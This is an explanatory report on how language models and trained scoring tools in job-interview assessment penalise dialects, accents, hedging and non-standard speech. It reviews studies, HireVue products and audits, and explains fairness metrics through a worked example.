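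The model produces the number in the same way as any other text, by estimating how likely each possible next word is. Before it prints a rating, it has a probability for each of the five numbers, and these give an expected score:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If a model assigns a probability of 55% to a score of 3 and 45% to a score of 4, the expected score is 3.45, but a model that always prints the most likely score will print 3. Slightly different wording might reverse the two probabilities. The expected score would rise by only 0.1, but the applicant would get a 4.

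Beliefs about professional speech could influence these probabilities through the text the model learned from, very little of which is in African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compared language varieties in ten models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 70 means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 70 equally likely words. The average was 71 for standard American English and 243 for African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models were given a passage in African American English, and all six assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation than to one in that dialect. A model could assign a sentence a low probability and still rate it highly, so these results show only that the models treat the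 standard as normal.

Later tuning may also teach a chatbot to treat some kinds of English as better than others. Developers often tune chatbots with reward models, which score possible replies so that the chatbot learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often scored mainstream English higher than African American English and were about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect.

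The prompt or scoring scale can also state a norm explicitly. Spark Hire's *English proficiency update in AI Video Review* describes a score that employers can already use. A "Neutral" candidate communicates clearly on the job and uses job-specific vocabulary. A "Strong" candidate differs only in doing so "with proper grammar and sentence structure". The company says the new scale puts less emphasis on minor grammar mistakes than the old one. Even so, an applicant who said "We was two people short, so I done the labels myself" could be clear and still miss the top grade. Spark Hire does not say what kind of model applies the scale.

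### Dialect prejudice since 2024

Linguists have long studied attitudes to speech with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in different language varieties and judge the speakers. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models by using written text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models were fairly positive about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. The tuning seems to have changed what the models said about a named group without changing how they reacted to its speech.

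Those models are now out of date, but newer ones show the same prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in a standard English and an African American English version with the same content. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to say that its writer sounded educated, by 69 points, or was hireable, by 31 points.

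The 77-point gap probably overstates the prejudice. "Professional" partly describes a convention, so someone who thought both varieties equally good might still call the standard one more professional because offices expect it. Convention is a less plausible explanation for the intelligence ratings, where 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect writers lower and the average gap was 18 points. Törnberg's texts also contained many dialect features, such as "ain't" and "gon'". An interview transcript would probably contain fewer, partly because speech recognition removes some.

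In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest for auditors to find. An employer who tested a scorer only by swapping names might conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants, and miss that it gave lower scores to African American English.

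Language models show this prejudice against German dialects as well as American ones. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) measured how strongly models associate dialect with various traits, on a scale where zero means no bias. For texts written in dialect, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on "uneducated", an essentially perfect association. The models also tended to associate dialect with being friendly, as German speakers do.

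The way a prompt presents applicants can make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge tweets with the same meaning in two dialects, and found more bias when the models judged both versions together than when they judged each one separately. Employers who use a language model would probably do better to have it rate each applicant separately than choose between two.

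### Hedges and missing articles

Hedges are phrases like "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of" that soften a claim. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models mark applicants down for hedging. They call such features "linguistic shibboleths", meaning small habits of speech that can reveal what group someone belongs to. For each of 100 software engineering interview questions, they prepared a hedged answer and a confident one, meant to have the same content. Seven openly available models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". Each model assessed 20 simulated ten-question interviews in each style.

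The confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61. The prompt defined 3 as "Meets Requirements", so hedging moved the average from just above that level to below it. Kharchenko and colleagues say that hedged answers scored 25.6% lower, but the drop is only 20%. The 25.6% seems to be how much higher the confident answers scored. Every model scored the confident answers higher, by amounts ranging from 0.39 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B.

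Some of this gap may come from content. When asked about handling several projects, the hedged applicant tries to prioritise by urgency and impact, while the confident one also mentions task management tools. A human rater could reasonably give the second answer slightly more credit. In another pair, the hedge makes the answer more accurate. The hedged applicant says that Big-O notation, which describes how a program's running time grows, is "mainly" about the worst case. The confident applicant leaves out "mainly", although programmers also use the notation for average cases.

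The models' explanations are better evidence that style mattered. In the 22 Llama 3.3 70B interviews that the researchers read, the model praised the clarity of 8 of the 11 confident applicants and none of the 11 who hedged. Phrases like "I think" seem unlikely to make an answer that much less clear.

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender, but the difference they cite is small. In a study of job interviews, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.3, a difference of about half a hedge in a 300-word answer. A penalty for hedging would therefore mostly hurt people who hedge a lot, whatever their gender, and might hardly change the gap between men's and women's average scores.

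Kharchenko and colleagues also tested answers without "a" and "the", which many second-language speakers leave out. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals, and a fifth came close to significance. The paper reports only statistical significance, so the penalty could be large or trivial.

### Telling a model to ignore style

Kharchenko and colleagues first tried to remove the penalty for hedging by telling the models not to apply it. They then added examples and asked the models to explain their reasoning before giving a score. Finally, they retrained the five models for which they had enough computing power. The table shows the remaining gap between confident and hedged answers.

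| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore hedging | With examples and reasoning | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
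| Phi 4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| **Average** | **0.666** | **0.596** | **0.516** | **0.228** |

The simple instruction reduced the average gap by only 11% and made two models worse. Adding examples and reasoning brought the reduction to 23%, but Gemma and the smaller Llama ended up with larger gaps than they started with. Vendors can't assume such an instruction works without testing it on the model they use. Current commercial models are far larger than most of these and may follow the instruction better.

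Retraining looks much more effective, though the averages exaggerate the improvement because the post-retraining average leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest gap. Among the five retrained models, the average gap fell from 0.551 to 0.228, a reduction of 59% rather than the reported 66%.

The retraining also has a more serious problem. It adjusted each model to make this total as small as possible:

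0.5 (h − c)² + 0.5 D + 0.2 R + 0.01 (h² + c²)

Here h and c are the expected scores for the hedged and confident answers, D is the difference between their rating probabilities, and R is the difference between the model's internal representations of them. The first three terms reward the model for treating the two answers alike, and the last rewards low scores. No term rewards accurate scoring, so a model that gave every applicant a 1 would do very well. Kharchenko and colleagues show that the gap shrank, but not that the retrained models could still tell a good answer from a bad one.

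Some hedges may be relevant to the score. An example in the longer prompt instructs the model to give the same rating to "I know how to use Python" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python", but the second is a weaker claim and may be more honest. It might be better to have the model check whether a hedge changes what the applicant says they can do. The longer prompt does make an exception for such hedges, but this example seems to contradict it.

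### Indian and British interviews

The studies above used tweets or texts written or edited for comparison. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) used recorded practice interviews with 99 job seekers in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland. They replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate them as a recruiter would. The prompt told the models not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 out of 5 for Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for UK transcripts, depending on the quality being rated.

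But the Indian answers may have been weaker. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of those recruited in the UK were at least 30 and probably had more work experience to describe. The UK group also spoke English as a first language. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the age difference. They had no human ratings to check the models' scores against.

They did check whether the applicants' language explained the gap. After they adjusted for sentence length, reading ease, vocabulary variety, hedging and assertive words, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling. They did not adjust for answer length, which could also have differed. Hedging had no significant effect, unlike in Kharchenko and colleagues' experiment. The hedges people use naturally may lower scores less than hedges added to every answer.

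Rao and colleagues conclude that the models preferred sophisticated words but penalised long sentences. Their own figures don't really support the second point, because the reading-ease formula already includes sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In their model of hireability, an extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014 if reading ease stays the same. But it normally won't, because the extra word also reduces reading ease by 1.015 points, and each point lost *raises* the score by 0.016. The overall effect is therefore:

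−0.014 + (1.015 × 0.016) ≈ +0.002

Longer sentences made almost no difference to scores, but longer words went with higher scores. An extra tenth of a syllable per word went with an increase of about 0.14 points. This pattern is close to the belief Markl and McNulty worried about, that long sentences are articulate, but it concerns words.

Rao and colleagues also put names suggesting different genders, castes and regions into 50 of the Indian transcripts and found no reliable effect on GPT-4o's scores. As in Törnberg's study, a test based on names would have missed whatever caused the larger gap.

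### Interviewers that ask follow-up questions

All of these results come from prompts that researchers wrote. A vendor's prompt might work better or worse, and outsiders know much less about the products employers use. Those products now often conduct the interview as well as score it. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026) describes systems that interview candidates by chat, voice or video as one of the fastest-growing kinds of workplace technology.

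Hirevue launched AI Interviewer, software that interviews applicants by voice, on June 18, 2026. According to Hirevue's *AI Interviewer*, a product page, the software suggests questions and scoring guides based on the job description, and the employer edits and approves them. Hirevue (2026) calls the guides "IO-validated", meaning that organisational psychologists have checked them. The software asks follow-up questions during the interview and, if the employer wants answers scored, assesses each one against the guide and explains its assessment. Recruiters see the scores and decide who goes further.

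HireVue says that OpenAI's language models generate the questions, hold the conversation and write summaries, while software from ElevenLabs transcribes the applicant's speech. The company does not say which model scores the answers, so the studies of prompted models may or may not apply to this product. HireVue's ordinary scored interviews still use the trained models described in the previous section.

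Follow-up questions could help people who give short answers. On an undated help page about its recorded interviews, HireVue says that if the audio of one answer is unusable, the whole interview goes unscored. It lists too few words and a "very strong accent" among the common causes. An interviewer that can say "Tell me more about that" might get a longer answer before the interview ends. It could also ask the warehouse worker what they themselves did to help solve the problem.

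The software has to decide when an answer needs a follow-up question. If it treats polished answers as complete and plain ones as vague, it may question some applicants much more closely than others. The extra questions would help applicants who had more to say, but those who had already answered fully might think they had answered badly and start to ramble. A transcript error could also lead the software to ask about something the applicant never said. And if the scoring guide rewards unprompted explanation, the follow-up might come too late to help.

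No study described here tests these possibilities. A vendor could test them by randomly choosing which applicants with short answers get follow-up questions. It could then compare the applicants' scores with ratings by people who read the complete answers, and check whether applicants with some accents or dialects get more follow-ups than others.

### Accent in models that take audio

Some language models process recordings directly, so a speaker's accent can affect the model's response even if the words are the same. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such models with recordings of 406 second-language speakers reading the same paragraph. Between them, the speakers had six first languages, including Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. In one task, the model acted as a senior human resources manager and assessed the speaker's competence, style, cultural fit and pay. In others,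 it suggested hobbies for the speaker or wrote a short story about an imaginary person.

Lin and colleagues measured how much the mix of responses differed between accents, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100. The difference averaged 2.3 for the hiring task and between 8 and 12 for the other tasks. Only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant accent effect in hiring, and for four models the difference was exactly zero.

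This test could have missed an accent effect. The speakers were reading a set paragraph, not answering an interview question, so a model might have given everyone much the same poor review and scored close to zero, however it would treat accents in a real interview. Lin and colleagues also compared second-language accents only with each other, so the test would not detect a model that marked all of them down equally compared with native speakers. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers reading 400 sentences each, 7 of the 12 models showed a significant accent effect in the hiring task, although the effects were again small.

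Comparing replies in pairs may reveal accent effects that rating them separately misses. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) studied the advice that audio models gave to speakers with different accents. Accent had no significant overall effect on how helpful the replies were rated. But when the researchers compared replies in pairs, those to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 32% of the time, the lowest share for any accent. The models were equally polite to everyone, so a speaker who got worse advice would probably not have noticed. Giving advice is a different task from scoring an interview, though, so the result may not carry over.

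### A field experiment with job applicants

The best evidence on a deployed product comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026). They advertised three technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and randomly assigned the applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview.

Only 40% of applicants invited to record an interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview. In the group with no interview, 85% confirmed they were still interested. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Telling applicants that AI, rather than a person, would score their answers made no significant difference, so they seem to have objected mainly to the recording. In a separate survey, people thought recorded interviews were less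 fair than live ones and expected more competition.

A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored 1,019 completed interviews. Another 25 applicants got no AI score because their answers were too short. Avery and colleagues don't name the tool, but like HireVue's, it analyzes only transcripts, uses RoBERTa and was trained on more than 125,000 rated interviews. Because it was trained on human ratings rather than prompted, the results don't show how a prompted model would perform.

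The AI tool rated women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters rated them 0.11 below. It also rated Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants above White and Asian applicants, while the recruiters did the reverse. Underrepresented minorities made up 42% of the AI tool's top 10% of applicants, compared with 30% of the recruiters'. The recruiters could hear the applicants and often see them, which may explain part of the difference. If the tool was HireVue's, its training also penalized score differences between groups.

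A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The difference for recruiters' scores was 4 points, which fell to 1 after controlling for the AI score. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, so it was a weak guide to any individual applicant's outcome.

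The recruiters were also less consistent than the tool. Their scores changed with the time of day, and their ratings of an applicant's first answer correlated closely with their ratings of the rest. An employer would have good reasons to choose the tool over the four recruiters.

But getting hired doesn't show that an applicant does the job well. The employers had probably interviewed many of the applicants they hired, and may have had much the same ideas about professional speech as the people whose ratings trained the tool. A model that had learned those ideas would be better at predicting who got hired, even if those ideas had nothing to do with how well anyone worked.

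## What bias tests measure and what they miss

A model can give every racial group the same average score and still take points off everyone who speaks a non-standard variety. The usual bias tests would miss this, because they compare applicants by race, gender and age, and few employers record which variety an applicant speaks. Tests that check scores against job performance may miss it too, because "performance" often means a supervisor's opinion, and supervisors may share the interview raters' beliefs about speech.

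Psychologists who study testing separate bias from fairness. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, define bias as systematic error that affects groups differently. Fairness is a judgement about values, so people can disagree about it even when they agree about the errors. In their example, a measure of height that shows men to be taller than women on average is not biased, because the difference is real. Similarly, a gap between two groups' interview scores doesn't prove bias, which can also exist when the scores are equal.

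### Selection rates and average scores

US employers usually begin by asking whether one group gets through much less often than another:

selection rate = applicants selected / all applicants in the group

selection-rate ratio = the group's selection rate / the most successful group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between one group's selection rate and the highest group's rate is a warning sign of adverse impact. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) reports that a US service employer using recorded interviews advanced 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The ratios were 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants, so the employer's own decisions fell below the threshold for both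 groups.

The ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Cohen's d, the measure of accent bias used earlier, doesn't:

d = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose one group scores 0.20 standard deviations below another on average, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. If an employer advances half of the higher group, 42% of the lower group will advance, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. If another employer advances only 10% of the higher group, 7% of the lower group will advance, and the ratio drops to 0.69. Both employers use the same scores, but only the second falls below the 0.80 required by the four-fifths rule. A vendor that reports a small standardized difference (d) has therefore not shown that every client will pass.

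DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) reports ratios for real applicants to internships and graduate jobs. HireVue's adaptability score sorts applicants into three tiers. No group's ratio for avoiding the bottom tier was below 0.8. Men reached the top tier at 0.95 times the rate of women. Hispanic applicants reached it most often, while Asian applicants did so at 0.79 times their rate and applicants of two or more races at 0.77 times.

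DCI averaged the ratios from separate employers to get these figures, so a reassuring average could include employers where one group did badly. Fortune (2026) describes a study of over 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened with algorithms from the company Pymetrics. More than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the results were unequal enough to prompt scrutiny under federal discrimination rules. The study did not cover interviews, but its results are a good reason to check each job separately.

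### Errors and job performance

Selection rates and averages leave open whether the scores are right. One way to find out is to compare the model's errors in each group:

average error = sum of (score − correct value) / number of applicants in the group

If the average error is zero in one group and −5 in another, the model underrates the second group by five points on average. A researcher may also compare the size of the errors, ignoring their signs, because a model that scores some people far too high and others far too low can have an average error of zero. Singhania and colleagues compared errors by race and gender for the models that Aspiring Minds built to score social skills. The differences were small, apart from one borderline result for race.

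That study used the average human rating as the "correct value", so its comparison can't detect prejudices that the model has copied from the raters. Hickman, Langer and colleagues' test of transcription errors has the same limitation.

Differential prediction avoids relying on the interview ratings by using job performance instead. It asks whether people with the same score go on to do equally well whichever group they belong to. The standard method, known as Cleary's test after a 1968 paper, fits this equation:

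performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group) + error

"Group" is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups, so a given score predicts the same performance in each. If only b₂ differs from zero, one group performs better than the other by a fixed amount at every score. If b₃ differs from zero, an extra point on the score predicts a larger increase in performance in one group than in the other.

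*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers find fixed gaps between groups' prediction lines more often than differences in slope. A single line for all groups usually predicts higher performance for racial minorities than is later measured. This means that hiring tests tend to favour minority applicants slightly, but only if the performance measures are fair.

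### HireVue's published results

Liff and colleagues compared women with men, people aged 40 or over with younger people, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones. In their main sample, the differences in the model's scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.06 standard deviations, where a negative number means that the first group scored lower. The largest gap was for Hispanic applicants on coordinating people and resources. Gaps this size are small, though a very selective employer could still break the four-fifths rule with a gap of 0.14.

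HireVue did not have applicants' self-reported race, gender or age for this sample, so it used software to guess them from video thumbnails. In an earlier study, the software was right 99% of the time for gender, 91% for age and 87% for race. Random labelling mistakes make groups look more alike than they are. With two groups, if 13% of the people given each label belonged to the other group, a true gap of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15.

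In four samples from employers, which used applicants' own descriptions of themselves, the differences ranged from −0.20 to 0.10. The lowest was for Black applicants to maintenance jobs at a manufacturer. In two insurance call centres, Black applicants scored about 0.10 above White applicants, so the model did not consistently score Black applicants lower. Liff and colleagues write that the confidence intervals included zero in 12 of the 14 comparisons, but their table shows only nine that did. In three of the other five, women scored below men, by 0.09 to 0.14. These gaps are small, but chance is a less convincing explanation for them than Liff and colleagues suggest.

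The average correlation of .24 between interview scores and job performance, reported earlier, came from 1,124 people, and the five employers' figures ranged from .20 to .27. Earlier research on structured interviews scored by people found an average of .32. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .24 means that about 58% of the people in the top half by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. That is useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is a weak basis for predicting how any one applicant will perform.

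Liff and colleagues report no test of differential prediction, so scores could mean different things in different groups despite the .24. They also did not compare applicants by dialect, social class or first language. The small gaps by race, gender and age are therefore no evidence about speakers of a regional dialect or people who learned English as adults.

### The penalty on group differences

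HireVue made these gaps small partly by design. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, describe the method, which adds a third part to the ridge regression explained earlier. The model chooses its weights to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (rating − score)² + λ Σ (weight)² + β Σ (group's average score − overall average score)²

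The third part grows when any group's average moves away from the overall average. A larger β pushes the group averages closer together. The software needs each person's group only during training, not when it scores new applicants. The researchers say this matters legally in the United States, where an employer may not adjust an applicant's score because of their race.

Rottman and colleagues, all from HireVue, tested the penalty on recorded interviews with 32,989 people applying to teach at one organisation. The organisation had hired 13,518 of them and later rated their teaching with a single question. Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below White teachers' ratings. The models learned from these performance ratings rather than from ratings of the interviews.

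| Penalty weight (β) | Correlation with performance ratings | Black–White difference in scores (d) | Overprediction for Black teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .556 | −0.617 | 0.134 |
| 0.3 | .543 | −0.412 | 0.238 |
| 1 | .521 | −0.240 | 0.325 |
| 10 | .488 | −0.071 | 0.407 |
| 100 | .482 | −0.046 | 0.419 |

The last column measures differential prediction. It shows how far, in standard deviations, a prediction line fitted to White teachers' data would overestimate Black teachers' performance ratings.

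A penalty of 1 cut the gap by about 60%, while the correlation fell only from .556 to .521. The strongest penalty removed nearly all of the gap, but the scores then explained a quarter less of the variation in performance ratings. The older method of deleting the features that separate the groups worked less well. Deleting 4,000 of about 16,000 features left a gap of 0.073 and reduced the correlation to .418. Hickman and colleagues' oversampling study instead evened out the groups' pass rates in the training data, but the models' pass rates became only slightly more equal, and accuracy tended to fall.

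Differential prediction tripled as the score gap shrank. The penalty changed the scores but not the performance ratings, so Black and White teachers with the same score now had different average ratings. Improving a model on one fairness test can therefore make it worse on another. Zhang and colleagues proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable for flexible models. Adjusting the ordinary model to meet the employer's target for equal selection creates differential prediction, unless the model already met that target.

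Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that whether that is a problem depends on why the ratings differed. If the teachers' raters were prejudiced, the penalty corrects for it, and the "overprediction" really means that they underrated the teachers. If the teachers performed differently, the penalty hides that difference. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on the ratings being correct.

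The penalty also doesn't specify which words should count for less. Suppose half of the Black applicants use a dialect that lowers their scores. The model could close the racial gap by no longer deducting points for the dialect. It could also keep that deduction and add points for something else that Black applicants mention more often, such as a historically Black college. The averages would then match, but a dialect speaker who went to another college would still lose points. Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger. Training a model to equalise groups without giving it data on group membership rewards it for inferring who belongs to each group. The model may then penalise minority applicants who resemble the majority, including some of the best qualified.

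In the 15 models that Liff and colleagues built, HireVue's psychologists chose a separate penalty for each competency. Communication got the highest, a β of 7, but it had over ten times as many training answers as any other competency, so the penalties may not be comparable. Human raters scored Asian applicants 0.18 standard deviations below White applicants on Communication, and the model scored them 0.04 below. The smaller gap is an improvement for Asian applicants on average, but it doesn't show what happened to those with strong accents, whom the raters may have marked down most.

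The penalty pulls every group towards the average, so it takes away a group's lead as well as its deficit. The human raters scored Black applicants above White applicants on 8 of the 15 competencies, by as much as 0.17, while the models did so on only one. The penalty may not account for all of this, because the two sets of figures come from different numbers of applicants and most of the differences are tiny.

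### The O'Neil audit

Markl and McNulty cite ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) on short answers. In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by *Weapons of Math Destruction* author Cathy O'Neil, examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. These assessments combined recorded answers with psychometric games and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the employer rejected the lowest-ranked, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

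ORCAA concluded that the HireVue assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It found that HireVue checked selection rates and average scores by race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue would not release an assessment if a group's disadvantage was both large and statistically significant. The company also dropped features that were closely related to race, gender or age, unless they predicted the outcome well. A dialect feature could be kept under that rule if raters disliked the dialect, because the feature would then predict their ratings.

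The audit was narrower than its conclusion suggests. It did not cover assessments built for particular clients. ORCAA judged accuracy by whether the models predicted the scores that trained raters would have given, or the results of psychometric tests, so it did not check whether the raters were right. It also accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the promised changes. When HireVue announced the results, it called the audited product a "representative use case", but ORCAA wrote that the use case was not necessarily representative and that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one.

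A company can close a gap between groups without making the outcome clearly fairer, as HireVue's handling of short answers shows. Its software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to analyse. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the model score them, after which the difference in rates disappeared.

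But the candidates' answers were still as short, and a model now scored answers that a person would have scored before. ORCAA does not report whether the scores rose or fell. The change could have helped these candidates, since a person might have scored them more harshly than the model did. HireVue was also planning to ask follow-up questions such as "Could you say more?", which would address the short answers themselves.

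HireVue had tested for accent bias by comparing native and non-native English speakers, but ORCAA gives no results. The company had not yet looked at regional accents. It had, however, made its models less sensitive to the choice between synonyms. ORCAA suggests that choosing "soda" or "pop" perhaps should not affect a score, but that choosing "client" or "customer" should. "Soda" and "pop" are regional words for the same drink, while "client" and "customer" can mean different things, as in a law firm and a shop. But many applicants would choose "client" because it sounds more professional. Without a rule for telling these cases apart, a developer could easily build into a model the belief that one word is better.

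The audit also raised the problem of people who never finish the assessment. HireVue found signs that some groups were more likely to give up partway through, and Fortune (2021) reported that this might have introduced a hidden selection bias into all of HireVue's data. Suppose an employer invites 100 people from each of two groups, 80 finish in one group and 60 in the other, and half of the finishers in each group pass. The selection-rate ratio is 1.0 among finishers but 0.75 among everyone invited, because 40 people pass from one group and 30 from the other.

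### An example with 120 applicants

Take two racial groups with 60 applicants each. In each group, 30 people speak a standard variety and 30 speak a vernacular, meaning everyday non-standard speech such as "We was two people short". Every set of 30 has the same mix of ability: ten people have a skill of 50, ten have 60 and ten have 70. The model adds 10 points for standard speech:

score = skill + 10 if the applicant speaks the standard variety

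The employer advances everyone who scores at least 70.

| Skill | Standard speaker's score | Result | Vernacular speaker's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | Rejected | 50 | Rejected |
| 60 | 70 | Advances | 60 | Rejected |
| 70 | 80 | Advances | 70 | Advances |

In each racial group, 20 standard speakers and 10 vernacular speakers advance. Both groups therefore have a selection rate of 50%, and the ratio of the two rates is 1.0. Their average scores are the same, so d is zero. The model's scores are on average 5 points too high in both groups. Cleary's test also shows no bias, because the relation between score and skill is the same in both groups.

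Comparing applicants by speech gives a very different result. Standard speakers advance at a rate of 67% and vernacular speakers at 33%, a ratio of 0.5. The average scores are 10 points apart, and d is about 1.2. If job performance depends only on skill, Cleary's test also detects the problem. Two people who both score 70 have different skills: 60 for the standard speaker and 70 for the vernacular speaker. With "vernacular" coded as 1, the equation is:

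performance = −10 + 1 × score + 10 × vernacular

The 10 at the end means that vernacular speakers perform 10 points better than their scores imply.

By Booth and colleagues' definition, this model is biased against vernacular speakers but not against either racial group. If nobody treats vernacular speakers as a group, the speech bonus looks like inaccuracy that affects everyone.

The example assumes that the two racial groups speak alike, which often isn't realistic. A penalty for African American English, for instance, would normally lower Black applicants' average score. Suppose half of one group speaks a vernacular, as before, but only 6 of the 60 people in the other group do. The selection rates are then 50% and 63%, and the ratio is 0.79. A racial test would barely detect this, even though the model deducts many points. If the second group had 18 vernacular speakers instead of 6, the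 ratio would be 0.88, and the model would pass.

The original example fits better when the vernacular is about equally common in every racial group, as a regional or working-class dialect might be. It also fits better when a vendor has already used a penalty to equalise racial groups' average scores without removing the deduction for dialect.

### When supervisors share the belief

Now suppose that the employer measures performance by asking supervisors, and that they also add 10 points for standard speech:

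performance rating = skill + 10 if the employee speaks the standard variety

This is the same formula as the score. Every applicant's performance rating would equal their interview score, and Cleary's equation becomes:

performance rating = 0 + 1 × score + 0 × vernacular

The employer has recorded how everyone speaks and tested for differential prediction, but no longer finds any, even though the model scores vernacular speakers exactly as it did before.

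| Comparison | By race | By speech, using true skill | By speech, using supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's d | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Difference in average error | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Performance gap at the same score | 0 | 10 points | 0 |

The selection rates for the two ways of speaking are still unequal, but the employer can now appear to justify the gap because its supervisors rate vernacular speakers as worse at the job. Reproducing the supervisors' prejudice also makes the model look better. Its scores have a correlation of .85 with skill and 1.0 with the supervisors' ratings. A vendor that picked the model with the highest correlation would choose the one that copies the supervisors most closely.

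Supervisors' ratings of the new employees might not correct the mistake. The vernacular speakers who advance all have a skill of 70, while the standard speakers who advance average 65. But the supervisors would rate the vernacular speakers at 70 and the standard speakers at 75. An employer that hired everyone who advanced would conclude that it had been too generous to the vernacular speakers, when it had actually required more skill of them.

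A test of differential prediction by speech measures how much the model's preference for "professional" speech differs from the supervisors' preference. If the model adds 10 points for such speech and supervisors add 5, the test shows a gap of 5, which is only part of the problem. If supervisors add 15, the gap reverses, and the model appears to be biased in favour of vernacular speakers.

Supervisors who see someone's work every day may well rely on speech less than an interviewer does, but researchers would need to check this. Speech could easily have influenced the performance measures that Liff and colleagues used. Two of the five employers used supervisors' ratings on a three-point scale. A third, a sports retailer's call centre, combined supervisors' evaluations with other measures, including customer surveys, and a fourth used customer surveys alone. The fifth, a health insurer, compared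 each salesperson's revenue with what the company had spent on marketing.

That fifth sample had the highest correlation, .27. This counts against the idea that the scores predict nothing except supervisors' opinions. But it is only one sample, of 228 people, and the score was for drive and initiative rather than communication. Customers' prejudices can also affect surveys and revenue.

### Data that would expose the effect

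To find the hidden 10 points, an employer would also need to know how each applicant speaks and have a measure of performance that their speech can't influence. In the example, even with that measure, the two groups look identical if the employer can compare applicants only by race. Recording speech isn't enough either, because the deduction looks deserved when the only measure of performance is the supervisors' ratings.

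Applicants could describe their own first language and dialect, or trained listeners who had not seen the scores could note features such as "we was" in the recordings. A bias test could measure job performance by the share of orders that warehouse staff pack correctly, or by having programmers' code reviewed by someone who has never heard them talk. These performance measures miss things that supervisors notice, such as whether a person helps colleagues, so they would work better as a check on supervisors' ratings than as a replacement.

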